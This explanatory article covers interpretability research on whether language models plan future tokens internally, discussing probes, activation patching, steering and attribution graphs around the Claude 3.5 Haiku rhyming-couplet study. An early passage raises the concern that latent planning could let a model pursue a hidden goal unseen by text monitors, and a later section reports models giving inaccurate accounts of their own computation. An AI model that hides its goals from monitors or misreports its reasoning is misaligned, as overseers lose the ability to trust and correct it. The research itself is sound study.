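# Internal planning in language models, and whether models represent themselves as planning

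## How a language model writes, and what planning ahead would mean

A language model plans internally when its network forms a representation of a later word before the model has written the words that lead up to it. Researchers also call this latent or implicit planning, to distinguish it from explicit planning, in which a model writes out its plan as text. A line of verse that ends on a good rhyme looks the same whether the network selected the rhyme at the start of the line or at its last word, so to detect internal planning, researchers have to read and alter the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

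Researchers are interested in internal planning partly because of AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model able to plan without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, add that tests of a model's behaviour may underestimate how much it plans. A separate question is whether a model that has a plan also represents itself as the one planning. A network could have a representation of the word "rabbit" that steers a whole line toward that word without having any representation of itself.

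### From text to the next token

Language models read and write text in tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters such as the line break. Most of them are autoregressive, which means that they produce text from left to right, one token per step. Such a model breaks the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$ in that order,

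$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\,P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid a,b),$$

where the upright bar means "given", so the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. At each step the model turns the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, often the most probable, and appends it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this procedure commits the model to its choices in sequence and makes earlier ones difficult to revisit. Other designs exist. The diffusion models that *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes start from a masked draft of the full text and refine every position in parallel, so the end of a line can take shape before its beginning. The puzzle about planning belongs to the autoregressive kind, where the end always comes last.

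Most of these models are transformers, neural networks with a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The network first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that does no processing of its own but lets all the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

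Every layer has two parts. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the hidden state after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

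where $h'_\ell$ is the hidden state once the attention part has added its contribution. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and earlier ones, and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. It cannot draw on later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, note that the network depends on the past only through attention.

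This arrangement makes planning possible. Each position outputs only the next token, but its hidden states can hold more information than that token requires, and later positions can use them. Suppose that at a line break the network computes that the coming line could end on "rabbit". It will output an ordinary first word, such as "His", but the representation of "rabbit" stays in the hidden states at the line break, where attention can retrieve it for any later word in the line.

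Developers first train these models to predict the next token, but Wu, Morris and Levine explain that this training can also favour computation that helps only with later tokens. Training adjusts the network to reduce its total prediction error across all positions, and the error at a late position depends partly on what the network computed at earlier ones. The network can therefore learn to compute features that are of no use at the current position but help further on, which they call pre-caching. Alternatively, the features that best serve the present token may happen to serve later ones as well, an explanation they call "breadcrumbs". They found evidence mostly for breadcrumbs in small models such as GPT-2, while pre-caching became more important in larger models.

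### Reading and altering hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as the word that will end the current line. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from those states, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use the information, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise.

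A feature is a structure in the space of hidden states, usually a direction, that corresponds to one concept. Researchers look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. To find features, they train auxiliary models such as transcoders, which reproduce an MLP's output using a large set of units, most of them inactive on any given text. They then label each unit by looking at the passages that activate it most.

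Steering means adding a vector to a hidden state $h$ while the model writes, $\tilde h = h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction of some concept and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the concept. If the output changes in the expected way, the direction has some causal influence, though steering can also disturb neighbouring features or work through pathways the model does not normally use.

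Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with one from another run. Ma and Rui, for example, run a model on a line of verse, save the hidden state at the line break, and insert it while the same model continues a line with a different rhyme sound. If the continuation tends to end on the first line's rhyme, the output depended on information in the saved state.

### The carrot and the rabbit

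The best-known case of apparent planning comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the company Anthropic released in October 2024. After the heading "A rhyming couplet:" they gave it this first line:

> He saw a carrot and had to grab it,

With the most probable token at every step, the model continued:

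> His hunger was like a starving rabbit

The last word must both rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the mention of a carrot and a hungry man.

A model could reach "rabbit" by improvising. It would write "His hunger was like a starving" without having selected an ending, and attention would combine the sound of "grab it" with the topic of carrots only at the last word, making "rabbit" likely. The risk is that the words already written limit which endings fit. "His hunger was a powerful" could easily end in "habit" but hardly in "rabbit", and another opening might leave no good rhyme. A model that planned would instead select "rabbit" early and write the line to lead to it.

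In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers recount that they set out to show that the model did not plan, and expected to find two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme. Instead, when they traced causes back from the last word, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

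The couplet alone would not have shown whether the model had planned it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." That line also rhymes and suits the carrot, but their analysis found no planning behind it. The features that promote "habit" began to matter only at the final token.

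### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two conditions, which apply to a model that has read $n$ tokens and holds a representation of some token or concept $t$. Forward planning requires that this representation cause the model to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$, so that at least one other token comes first. Backward planning requires that the representation also cause the model to output a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning words that lead up to $t$ and make it fit.

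Their example of the difference between the two conditions is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". On reaching "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, it meets the condition for forward planning. But the only word in between is "is", which a model can predict without knowing which city comes next. The representation of Austin probably didn't help produce "is", and if it didn't, the model has done no backward planning. The couplet is a better test of backward planning, because "like a starving" suits an animal but not a habit. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the end.

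Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use the same two terms more loosely in *What's the Plan?*. They define forward planning as creating representations, at earlier positions, that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens before the goal. They apply the stricter requirements only to "successful" planning, where the early representations must causally contribute to the goal token and the words in between must make that token more likely.

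The two definitions can classify the same experimental result differently. Maar and colleagues could count a hidden state that encodes the coming rhyme as forward planning even if it has no effect on the output, but Hanna and Ameisen would not. The definitions can also differ on changes to the middle of the line. Suppose steering toward a new rhyme changes the words in between, but the new words lead to that rhyme no better than the old ones did. This is unsuccessful backward planning under the looser definition, but not backward planning at all under the stricter one. Nainani and colleagues' definition falls somewhere between. It requires that a feature promote a later token, and that subtracting the feature change the next token, change at least one token on the way, and remove the later token from the output. This excludes the Texas case if "is" stays the same after the subtraction, but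 it does not require the words on the way to suit the target.

Hanna and Ameisen's version is the safer standard, because a model can encode future tokens without planning. They imagine one model that always outputs the same token and another that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of either model's future tokens, though neither task requires a plan.

### Five claims

To say that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

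1. Future content is decodable. At the line break, a probe can read from the hidden state that the coming line will end on "rabbit".
2. The future content causes the later word. If researchers remove or replace the representation of "rabbit", the line no longer ends that way.
3. The future content shapes the words between. The same representation leads the model to write "like a starving", which prepares for a rabbit.
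4. The model can report it. If someone stops the model at the line break and asks how the line will end, it answers "rabbit", and it does so because of that representation.
5. The model represents itself as planning. Some internal state represents the model as the one aiming at "rabbit", beyond representing the word.

Each claim needs its own test. Probing tests only whether information can be decoded from a model's hidden states. Ma and Rui call what a probe finds a "planning-compatible representation" and what patching finds a "causally active planning site". Their results support this distinction. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen and Llama families, a probe could decode rhyme information at the line break, but replacing the hidden state there had almost no effect on the rhyme. Steering and patching can show that an early representation causes the last word. They don't show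 whether it also affects the words in between unless someone checks that those words fit the new target better than the old one, as the Texas sentence illustrates.

Asking the model is a poor substitute for any of this. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Even a correct report can mislead, because a model that answers "rabbit" at the line break may have reread the first line and worked out a likely rhyme on the spot, with no access to any plan. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation. Its method is to inject the representation of a known concept into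 the network and check whether the model's statements about its own state change to match.

Whether a model represents itself as planning is even harder to test, because the features researchers have found provide little evidence about it. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, the planning features appeared simply to represent the planned word, both in planning contexts and elsewhere. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used to redirect couplets also responds to the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when it is misspelled. Such a feature can represent the content of a plan without representing that it is a plan or whose plan it is. A sentence like "I will end this line on rabbit" would not settle the question either, since people often write such sentences and a model can learn to produce them from their texts. A model might also represent itself as planning but be unable to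 report it, so a failed report would not rule out self-representation. The evidence would have to come from an internal state that distinguishes the model's own plan from one it is only reading about. Philosophical accounts of intention differ on how much more than that a planner needs.

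## Reading future content from hidden states

Probe studies test the weakest of the five claims, that a model's hidden states contain information about text it has not yet written. Researchers have used probes to predict the next few tokens, the length of a response, the animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question, often with accuracy well above chance. Whether these results are evidence of planning depends on what else could produce them.

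### How a probe study works

Researchers first choose a layer, a position in the text, and a property of the text that will follow. The property can be a category, such as the last word of a line, or a number, such as the length of the response in tokens. The model must not have written it yet at the chosen position, and the next token alone should not reveal it. The researchers then run the model on many prompts, save the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and let the model write. They label each hidden state with the property's value in the resulting response, such as 212 for a response of 212 tokens.

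The simplest probe is linear. It predicts a number as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state,

$$\hat y = w^\top h_t^{(\ell)} + b,$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, $w$ contains one weight for each of its entries, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the predictions $\hat y$ come close to the labels, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. For categories, the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead. This can find patterns that a weighted sum misses, but it can also work out the property by itself from raw ingredients in the hidden state.

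A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers test it on examples it wasn't trained on. They usually choose the layer using a third set of examples, because picking the layer that scores best on the test examples would inflate the reported score.

The score then needs a baseline. The easiest one always makes the same guess, such as the median length or the most common category. Another uses word frequencies, such as which token most often follows which. A stricter one predicts the property from the prompt's text, without any hidden states. Researchers can also train the same probe on shuffled labels, to see how well it scores when the labels are unrelated to the hidden states, or test the original probe on a different dataset.

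In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used most of these baselines. They gave grade-school maths problems to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and trained a linear probe to predict the length of each response from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Responses averaged a little over 200 tokens.

| Prediction based on | Average error, in tokens |
|---|---|
| The median length, for every prompt | 58.7 |
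| The prompt's length | 52.4 |
| The prompt's words | 52.0 |
| The prompt's length and words | 50.5 |
| The hidden states | 42.3 |

Word counts from the prompt account for half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median length. The other half could come from information about the coming response, or from hidden states capturing the problem's difficulty better than word counts do. Hard problems take longer to solve whether or not the model has planned anything. No predictor that uses only the prompt could be perfect, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues had the model answer each problem ten times, each answer's length differed from the median of the others by about 35 tokens on average.

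### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tested how many upcoming tokens researchers could recover from a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model writes "New York City". Pal and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at "in" to predict "York". They also transplanted that hidden state into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether it would then write "New York City". The transplant worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten artificial tokens trained to bring out the information. At some layers, this method recovered the model's later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

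Two design choices make it hard to interpret these figures as evidence of planning. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The transplant run also received the tokens written so far, so "New" was already in the model's input when it predicted "York". Accuracy was 95% where the model was most confident of its next token and 26% where it was least confident, so future tokens were easiest to recover where the text was most predictable and planning was least necessary. Fixed names like "New York" don't explain the whole result, though, because accuracy was no higher on multi-token names than elsewhere.

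Wu and colleagues asked why hidden states contain information about future tokens. The model may compute it specifically for use at later tokens (pre-caching), or it may be a by-product of computation that is useful for the current prediction (breadcrumbs). To separate the two, they used "myopic" training, which rules out pre-caching. In ordinary training, a prediction error at the tenth token also adjusts what the network computes at the third. Myopic training blocks that adjustment, so the computation at each position is trained only to predict the next token. Later positions can still use whatever earlier ones computed.

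"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" compares ordinary training with myopic training, in which hidden states are not trained to help predict later tokens. It calls the resulting loss of accuracy the myopia gap. For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the prediction error (cross-entropy) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, a gap of 0.12. A version that could not use earlier positions scored 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. The paper therefore favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models, in which the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

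An artificial task showed that models do learn to pre-cache when they have to. The model received a series of random numbers $x_n$. At some steps it had only to repeat the current number, and at others it had to output

$$y_n=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the ten numbers before it. Ten sines are too many to compute well in one go, so it pays to compute each one when its number arrives, even though it is of no use yet. The ordinary model learned to do this, and probes found the stored sines. In one version of the task its error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 it would have got by always answering zero.

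Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, returned to the question with Gemma 2, a larger model from Google. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later position. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token $j$ after they remove a feature at position $i$, then

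$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mainly serve later tokens and low for those that mainly serve the next one. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further on, and checked which features it relied on. It relied less on features with a high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that the ability to look ahead does not come from implicit planning.

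The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A stored sine is pre-cached, but it isn't a plan, because it doesn't steer the output toward anything. A plan can also help with the next token. If a representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps the model choose the first word of the line, it could count as a breadcrumb by this measure. Evidence for breadcrumbs counts against computation that helps only with later tokens, but it doesn't rule out backward planning.

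Standard training may give models little reason to plan. Hanna and Ameisen cite a suggestion from Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan's 2024 paper on the pitfalls of next-token prediction. It concerns teacher forcing, the practice of training a model on correct preceding text instead of on its own output. When a model trains on a couplet, for example, it predicts each word of the second line from the poet's preceding words, which already set up the rhyme. A model that fails to plan makes a few errors mid-line but can still easily predict the last word. When it writes by itself, it has to set up the rhyme without the poet's words. Hanna and Ameisen add that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because a bad start can then lower the model's reward.

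### Properties of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They tried to predict properties of a whole response from hidden states at the end of the prompt, and said that a model shows "response planning" if a probe can do this better than chance. They chose six properties:

| Property | Task for the model | Possible values |
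|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | Follow a general instruction | A number of tokens |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Up to 8 |
| Animal in a story | Continue a story with a new animal character | 4 animals |
| Final answer | Explain first, then choose an option | 5 options |
| Whether the answer is right | Analyse and answer a hard question | Yes or no |
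| Whether the model's stance fits the facts | Discuss a statement, then support it or not | Yes or no |

They tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, along with the base versions that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. In the chat models, the predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the real ones, and in the base models more weakly. For the four properties with fixed categories, both kinds of model scored above random guessing. Hanna and Ameisen later repeated the animal test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and obtained similar results, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 matches accuracy when categories are equally common, and random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25.)

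The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. Larger models gave better predictions within each of four model families, but not always across families. Length and number of steps were easiest to read in the middle layers, while the animal and the final answer emerged in later layers.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for some of these properties. Whether a model answers correctly depends heavily on the question's difficulty, and a probe could learn to judge difficulty from the hidden states even if the model had prepared no answer. A story's first sentence may likewise make a frog more likely than an owl to appear later. A text baseline like the one Merzouk and colleagues used for length would have shown how much of the accuracy came from such hints.

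Dong and colleagues then tracked two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of the answer, throughout the response. Prediction accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They interpret this as three phases, in which the model first outlines its response, then focuses on individual words, and finally has enough context for the outcome to be clear again.

The probe's weaker performance in the middle of responses could also come from its training data. To get more examples, the researchers cut responses off several tokens before the animal or the answer appeared and used the hidden states from there as well. The probe was therefore trained on the ends of prompts and on passages shortly before the answer, with few examples from the middle. The extra examples also make the main result harder to interpret, since a state taken just before the animal's name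 can draw on words such as "chatty" that already hint at a parrot.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate, before answering, how many tokens their answers would contain. They compared each estimate with the length of the response the model had given to the original prompt. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even after a few worked examples. Most chat models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more information about the coming response than the models can explicitly access.

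The comparison favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the chat models had none. Asking for an estimate could also have changed the answer. But unfamiliarity with tokens as a unit does not explain the failure on its own, because Spearman correlation measures only whether longer responses received higher estimates. The result is a clear case of a model's report not reflecting future content that can be decoded from its hidden states. It does not show whether the model lacks access to the information or has not learned to express it as a number.

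### Length and answers as the response unfolds

Merzouk and colleagues also tested whether hidden states in the middle of a response add anything to the initial estimate. They compared a probe that reads every position with a countdown, which takes the prediction from the end of the prompt and subtracts one per token. On the maths problems, Llama's average error was 44.0 tokens with the countdown and 36.6 with the probe. The probe's error was lower by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the hidden states usually contained a revised estimate.

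When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to correct itself, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable positions, it fell by 0.7. These revisions seem sensible, but the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot rule this out.

Merzouk and colleagues then used the probe's direction for steering. Depending on the steering strength, Llama's average response shrank from 227 tokens to 155 or grew to 283. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar effect in models that write out long reasoning, and suggests that the vectors may work by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning. If so, steering can change the length without any plan for it, because a model that is slightly less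 likely to stop at each step will write more even if it has no estimate of the total. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their results because they did not show that the model uses the estimate. They also did not compare their vector with a random one.

*LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write responses of a requested length, in part by having them count the words in their own earlier output. After this training, a probe at Qwen2.5-7B's first generated token predicted the response's final length better than it did after other kinds of training. But when a model follows a length instruction more closely, its final length is also easier to predict from the instruction itself, so the probe may have been detecting the requested length.

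Other results suggest that these estimates reflect loose tendencies. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how far a model was through its reasoning. The best probe picked the right interval 35.9% of the time, and 21.2% on reasoning longer than anything in its training data. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took the beginning of a written chain of reasoning and changed only its first token. A token that typically opens longer reasoning made the remainder longer, and one that typically opens shorter reasoning made it shorter, so the length was not yet fixed when the prompt ended.

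How far ahead a probe can predict depends on the task, and this is clearer when the probe predicts final answers. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models on 12 tasks while the models reasoned in writing. One task was to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, or chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then exceeded 90%. On easier questions, the early hidden states gave a rough indication of the answer. Xu and colleagues describe this indication as a gist from pattern-matching, and conclude that the models mostly work one step at a time.

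This fits Dong and colleagues' findings, because their multiple-choice questions were about common sense, where a model can form a good guess as soon as it has read the question. Models can hardly do the counting task without writing out the steps, so there was no early answer to find. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in small artificial tasks. When models produced strings from a formal grammar, the computation before each output mainly concerned the next few tokens, but when they had to find a path, it also contained a good deal of information about later tokens.

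### Decodable without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's imaginary model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on makes it possible to work out exactly how a probe can succeed where there is no plan. Suppose the hidden state represents the current number $n$ in a form that a linear probe can read, so that $n=w^\top h+b$. The number $k$ steps later is

$$n+2k = w^\top h + (b+2k).$$

If a model is counting and its hidden state represents only the current number, a probe that reads that number can also predict the number a hundred steps ahead without error, using the same weights and a different constant. Merzouk and colleagues ran a similar test, asking models to count down from a given number to zero. The probe predicted the length of Llama's response to within about 5 tokens, compared with 150 for guessing the median length. To do this, it needed only the starting number, which was in the prompt.

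Where the future follows from the past in a regular way, a probe can predict future content from a hidden state that represents only the past. For example, a state that represents a question's topic, genre and difficulty will allow a probe to predict a lot about the answer. Even if the state also represents something about the future, only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

Hanna and Ameisen did this for the animal stories, in an appendix that replies to Dong and colleagues. They paired each prompt with another that had led the model to write about a different animal. While the model continued the first story, they replaced its hidden states at the last token of the prompt with those from the second, at every layer. This replaced everything a probe at that position could have read, so if that information determined the animal, the second prompt's animal should have appeared.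 It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and the original animal stayed in most cases. Ma and Rui found a similar difference between probing and patching results in rhyming couplets.

The words before the animal's name showed no sign of being chosen to fit it either. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but "small" and "curious" could describe many animals. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models were probably not planning in these stories.

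The experiment is good evidence that the decoded information at the last token did not determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model had no plan anywhere. The rest of the first prompt stayed in place, so the model could still attend to the hidden states of its opening sentence. A plan spread over several of those positions would have survived the swap, as would a tendency to pick a suitable animal from the context only when the sentence needed one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that researchers might have to alter several features at once to get a strong effect.

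Dong and colleagues left the causal question open, calling it a primary challenge for future research. Part of the disagreement is over what "planning" means. Successful decoding is enough under Dong and colleagues' definition and under the looser one of Maar and colleagues, but the animal in the story fails the first condition of Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

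## Tracing a rhyme word back to the line before it

In probe studies, researchers choose a property in advance and test whether they can read it from a hidden state. With attribution graphs, they start from a word the model wrote and trace back through the network to find the features that led to it. Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" in this way, then altered the features they had found to test whether a representation at the line break causes the last word of the couplet and whether it also shapes the words in between.

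### Replacing neurons with features

Instead of tracing causes through individual neurons, researchers can trace them through the features of a transcoder, an approach that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024. Lindsey and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that the features at layer $\ell$ read, their activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

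$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The transcoder learns the matrices $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ for reading and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for writing, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output, and penalizes feature activity so that most features stay at zero. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

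A cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers at once, which makes the resulting graphs shorter. Networks often pass the same information through many layers and amplify it on the way. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a small research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the transcoder's causal structure differs from the network's.

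### Building a graph for one prompt

Researchers can replace all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder's features to get a "replacement model", which is easier to inspect but only roughly matches the original. In tests that excluded very predictable tokens, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%.

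To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model in two ways. First, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token, as an "error node". These nodes can influence later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. Second, they record the attention patterns (the weights that attention heads assign to earlier positions) and the factors that the network uses to rescale its hidden states, and hold both fixed. With these corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

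Freezing the attention patterns also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the researchers can calculate them exactly. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct routes between the two, including those through attention heads. The total input to $t$ is the sum of these contributions. To take an invented example, if a rhyme feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, it contributes 2 to the input of the "rabbit" feature.

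An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each contribution and rescale it so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. If the matrix $M$ contains the rescaled values, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

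$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\cdots=(I-M)^{-1}-I.$$

Here $M^2$ covers the paths with two steps, $M^3$ those with three, and $I$ is the identity matrix. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the connections.

Hundreds of nodes can still remain. The researchers then work by hand, labelling the features and grouping those that play a similar role into "supernodes". In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough. The final diagram therefore depends on human judgement, though Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. According to Anthropic,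 analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours.

### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

The corrections guarantee that the replacement and the real model agree on the output, but the two may reach it by different mechanisms. To measure the difference, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both versions of their research model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

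*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one reason a traced circuit can differ from the model's actual computation. In a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew, a cross-layer transcoder represented a deep circuit with several steps as a sum of shallow, one-step circuits. This explanation matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model computed it. The penalty that keeps features sparse can encourage such rewriting.

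For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the real model. Some of these tests are less informative than they look, because their technique holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output as the most important confirmation. If the last word of a line changes from "rabbit" to "habit", that result doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the features in between.

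### From "it" to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" starts from the end of the unfinished line "His hunger was like a starving", where the network computes the probabilities for the last word. The graph connects the first line to "rabbit" in three steps, largely through the line break:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et".
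2. These activate features for possible endings of the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit", before the model has written any of that line.
3. At the end of the second line, the candidate features contribute to "say rabbit" features, which raise the score of the token "rabbit".

The third step is to distinguish two kinds of feature. A "say rabbit" feature makes "rabbit" more likely as the next token, while a "rabbit" feature represents the word but doesn't necessarily make the model write it immediately. In the paper's example of two-step recall, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, all the steps lead to the next word, so the model doesn't need to represent a word that it will write later.

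"Rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, which suggests that the model had narrowed down the possible endings but not yet chosen one. Lindsey and colleagues see this as a sign of planning, because a network that merely predicted its own output would be less likely to represent an ending it wasn't going to use. This argument is suggestive at best, since a good prediction can also include several possibilities, as next-token probabilities always do. A better test of planning is whether changing the candidate words changes the line.

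### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues first intervened at the line break and measured how the probabilities for the last word changed, without having the model rewrite the rest of the line. To suppress a feature, they set its activation to a negative multiple of the original value. When they suppressed "rabbit", the preferred ending became "habit", the other candidate in the graph. Perrigo's *TIME* article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that suppressing the features for the rhyme sound instead made the line end in "jaguar", which makes sense in the line but doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Both results fit the graph, in which the rhyme features produce a set of candidates and the word features determine which one the model prefers.

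Suppression alone is weak evidence for planning. Suppressing the concept of a rabbit might make the word less likely later even if the model does not normally use that concept to plan. The researchers therefore also introduced an unrelated word, "green", by activating a feature at the line break that had played the same role in a separate poem, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". The model then tended to end the line with "green", even though it breaks the rhyme. Neither the sound of "grab it" nor the topic of carrots and hunger explains this result, so the information must have come from the altered line break.

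Activating "green" anywhere in the text might still have had the same effect. To check, the researchers moved the combined intervention from one token to the next and measured the probability of a different ending each time. It had an effect only at the line break. This is the most informative of the tests on the last word, because an intervention that simply made "green" more likely should work best right before the last word, where it has a direct path to the output and little time to fade. The effect of an intervention at the line break has to pass through attention to reach the end of the line.

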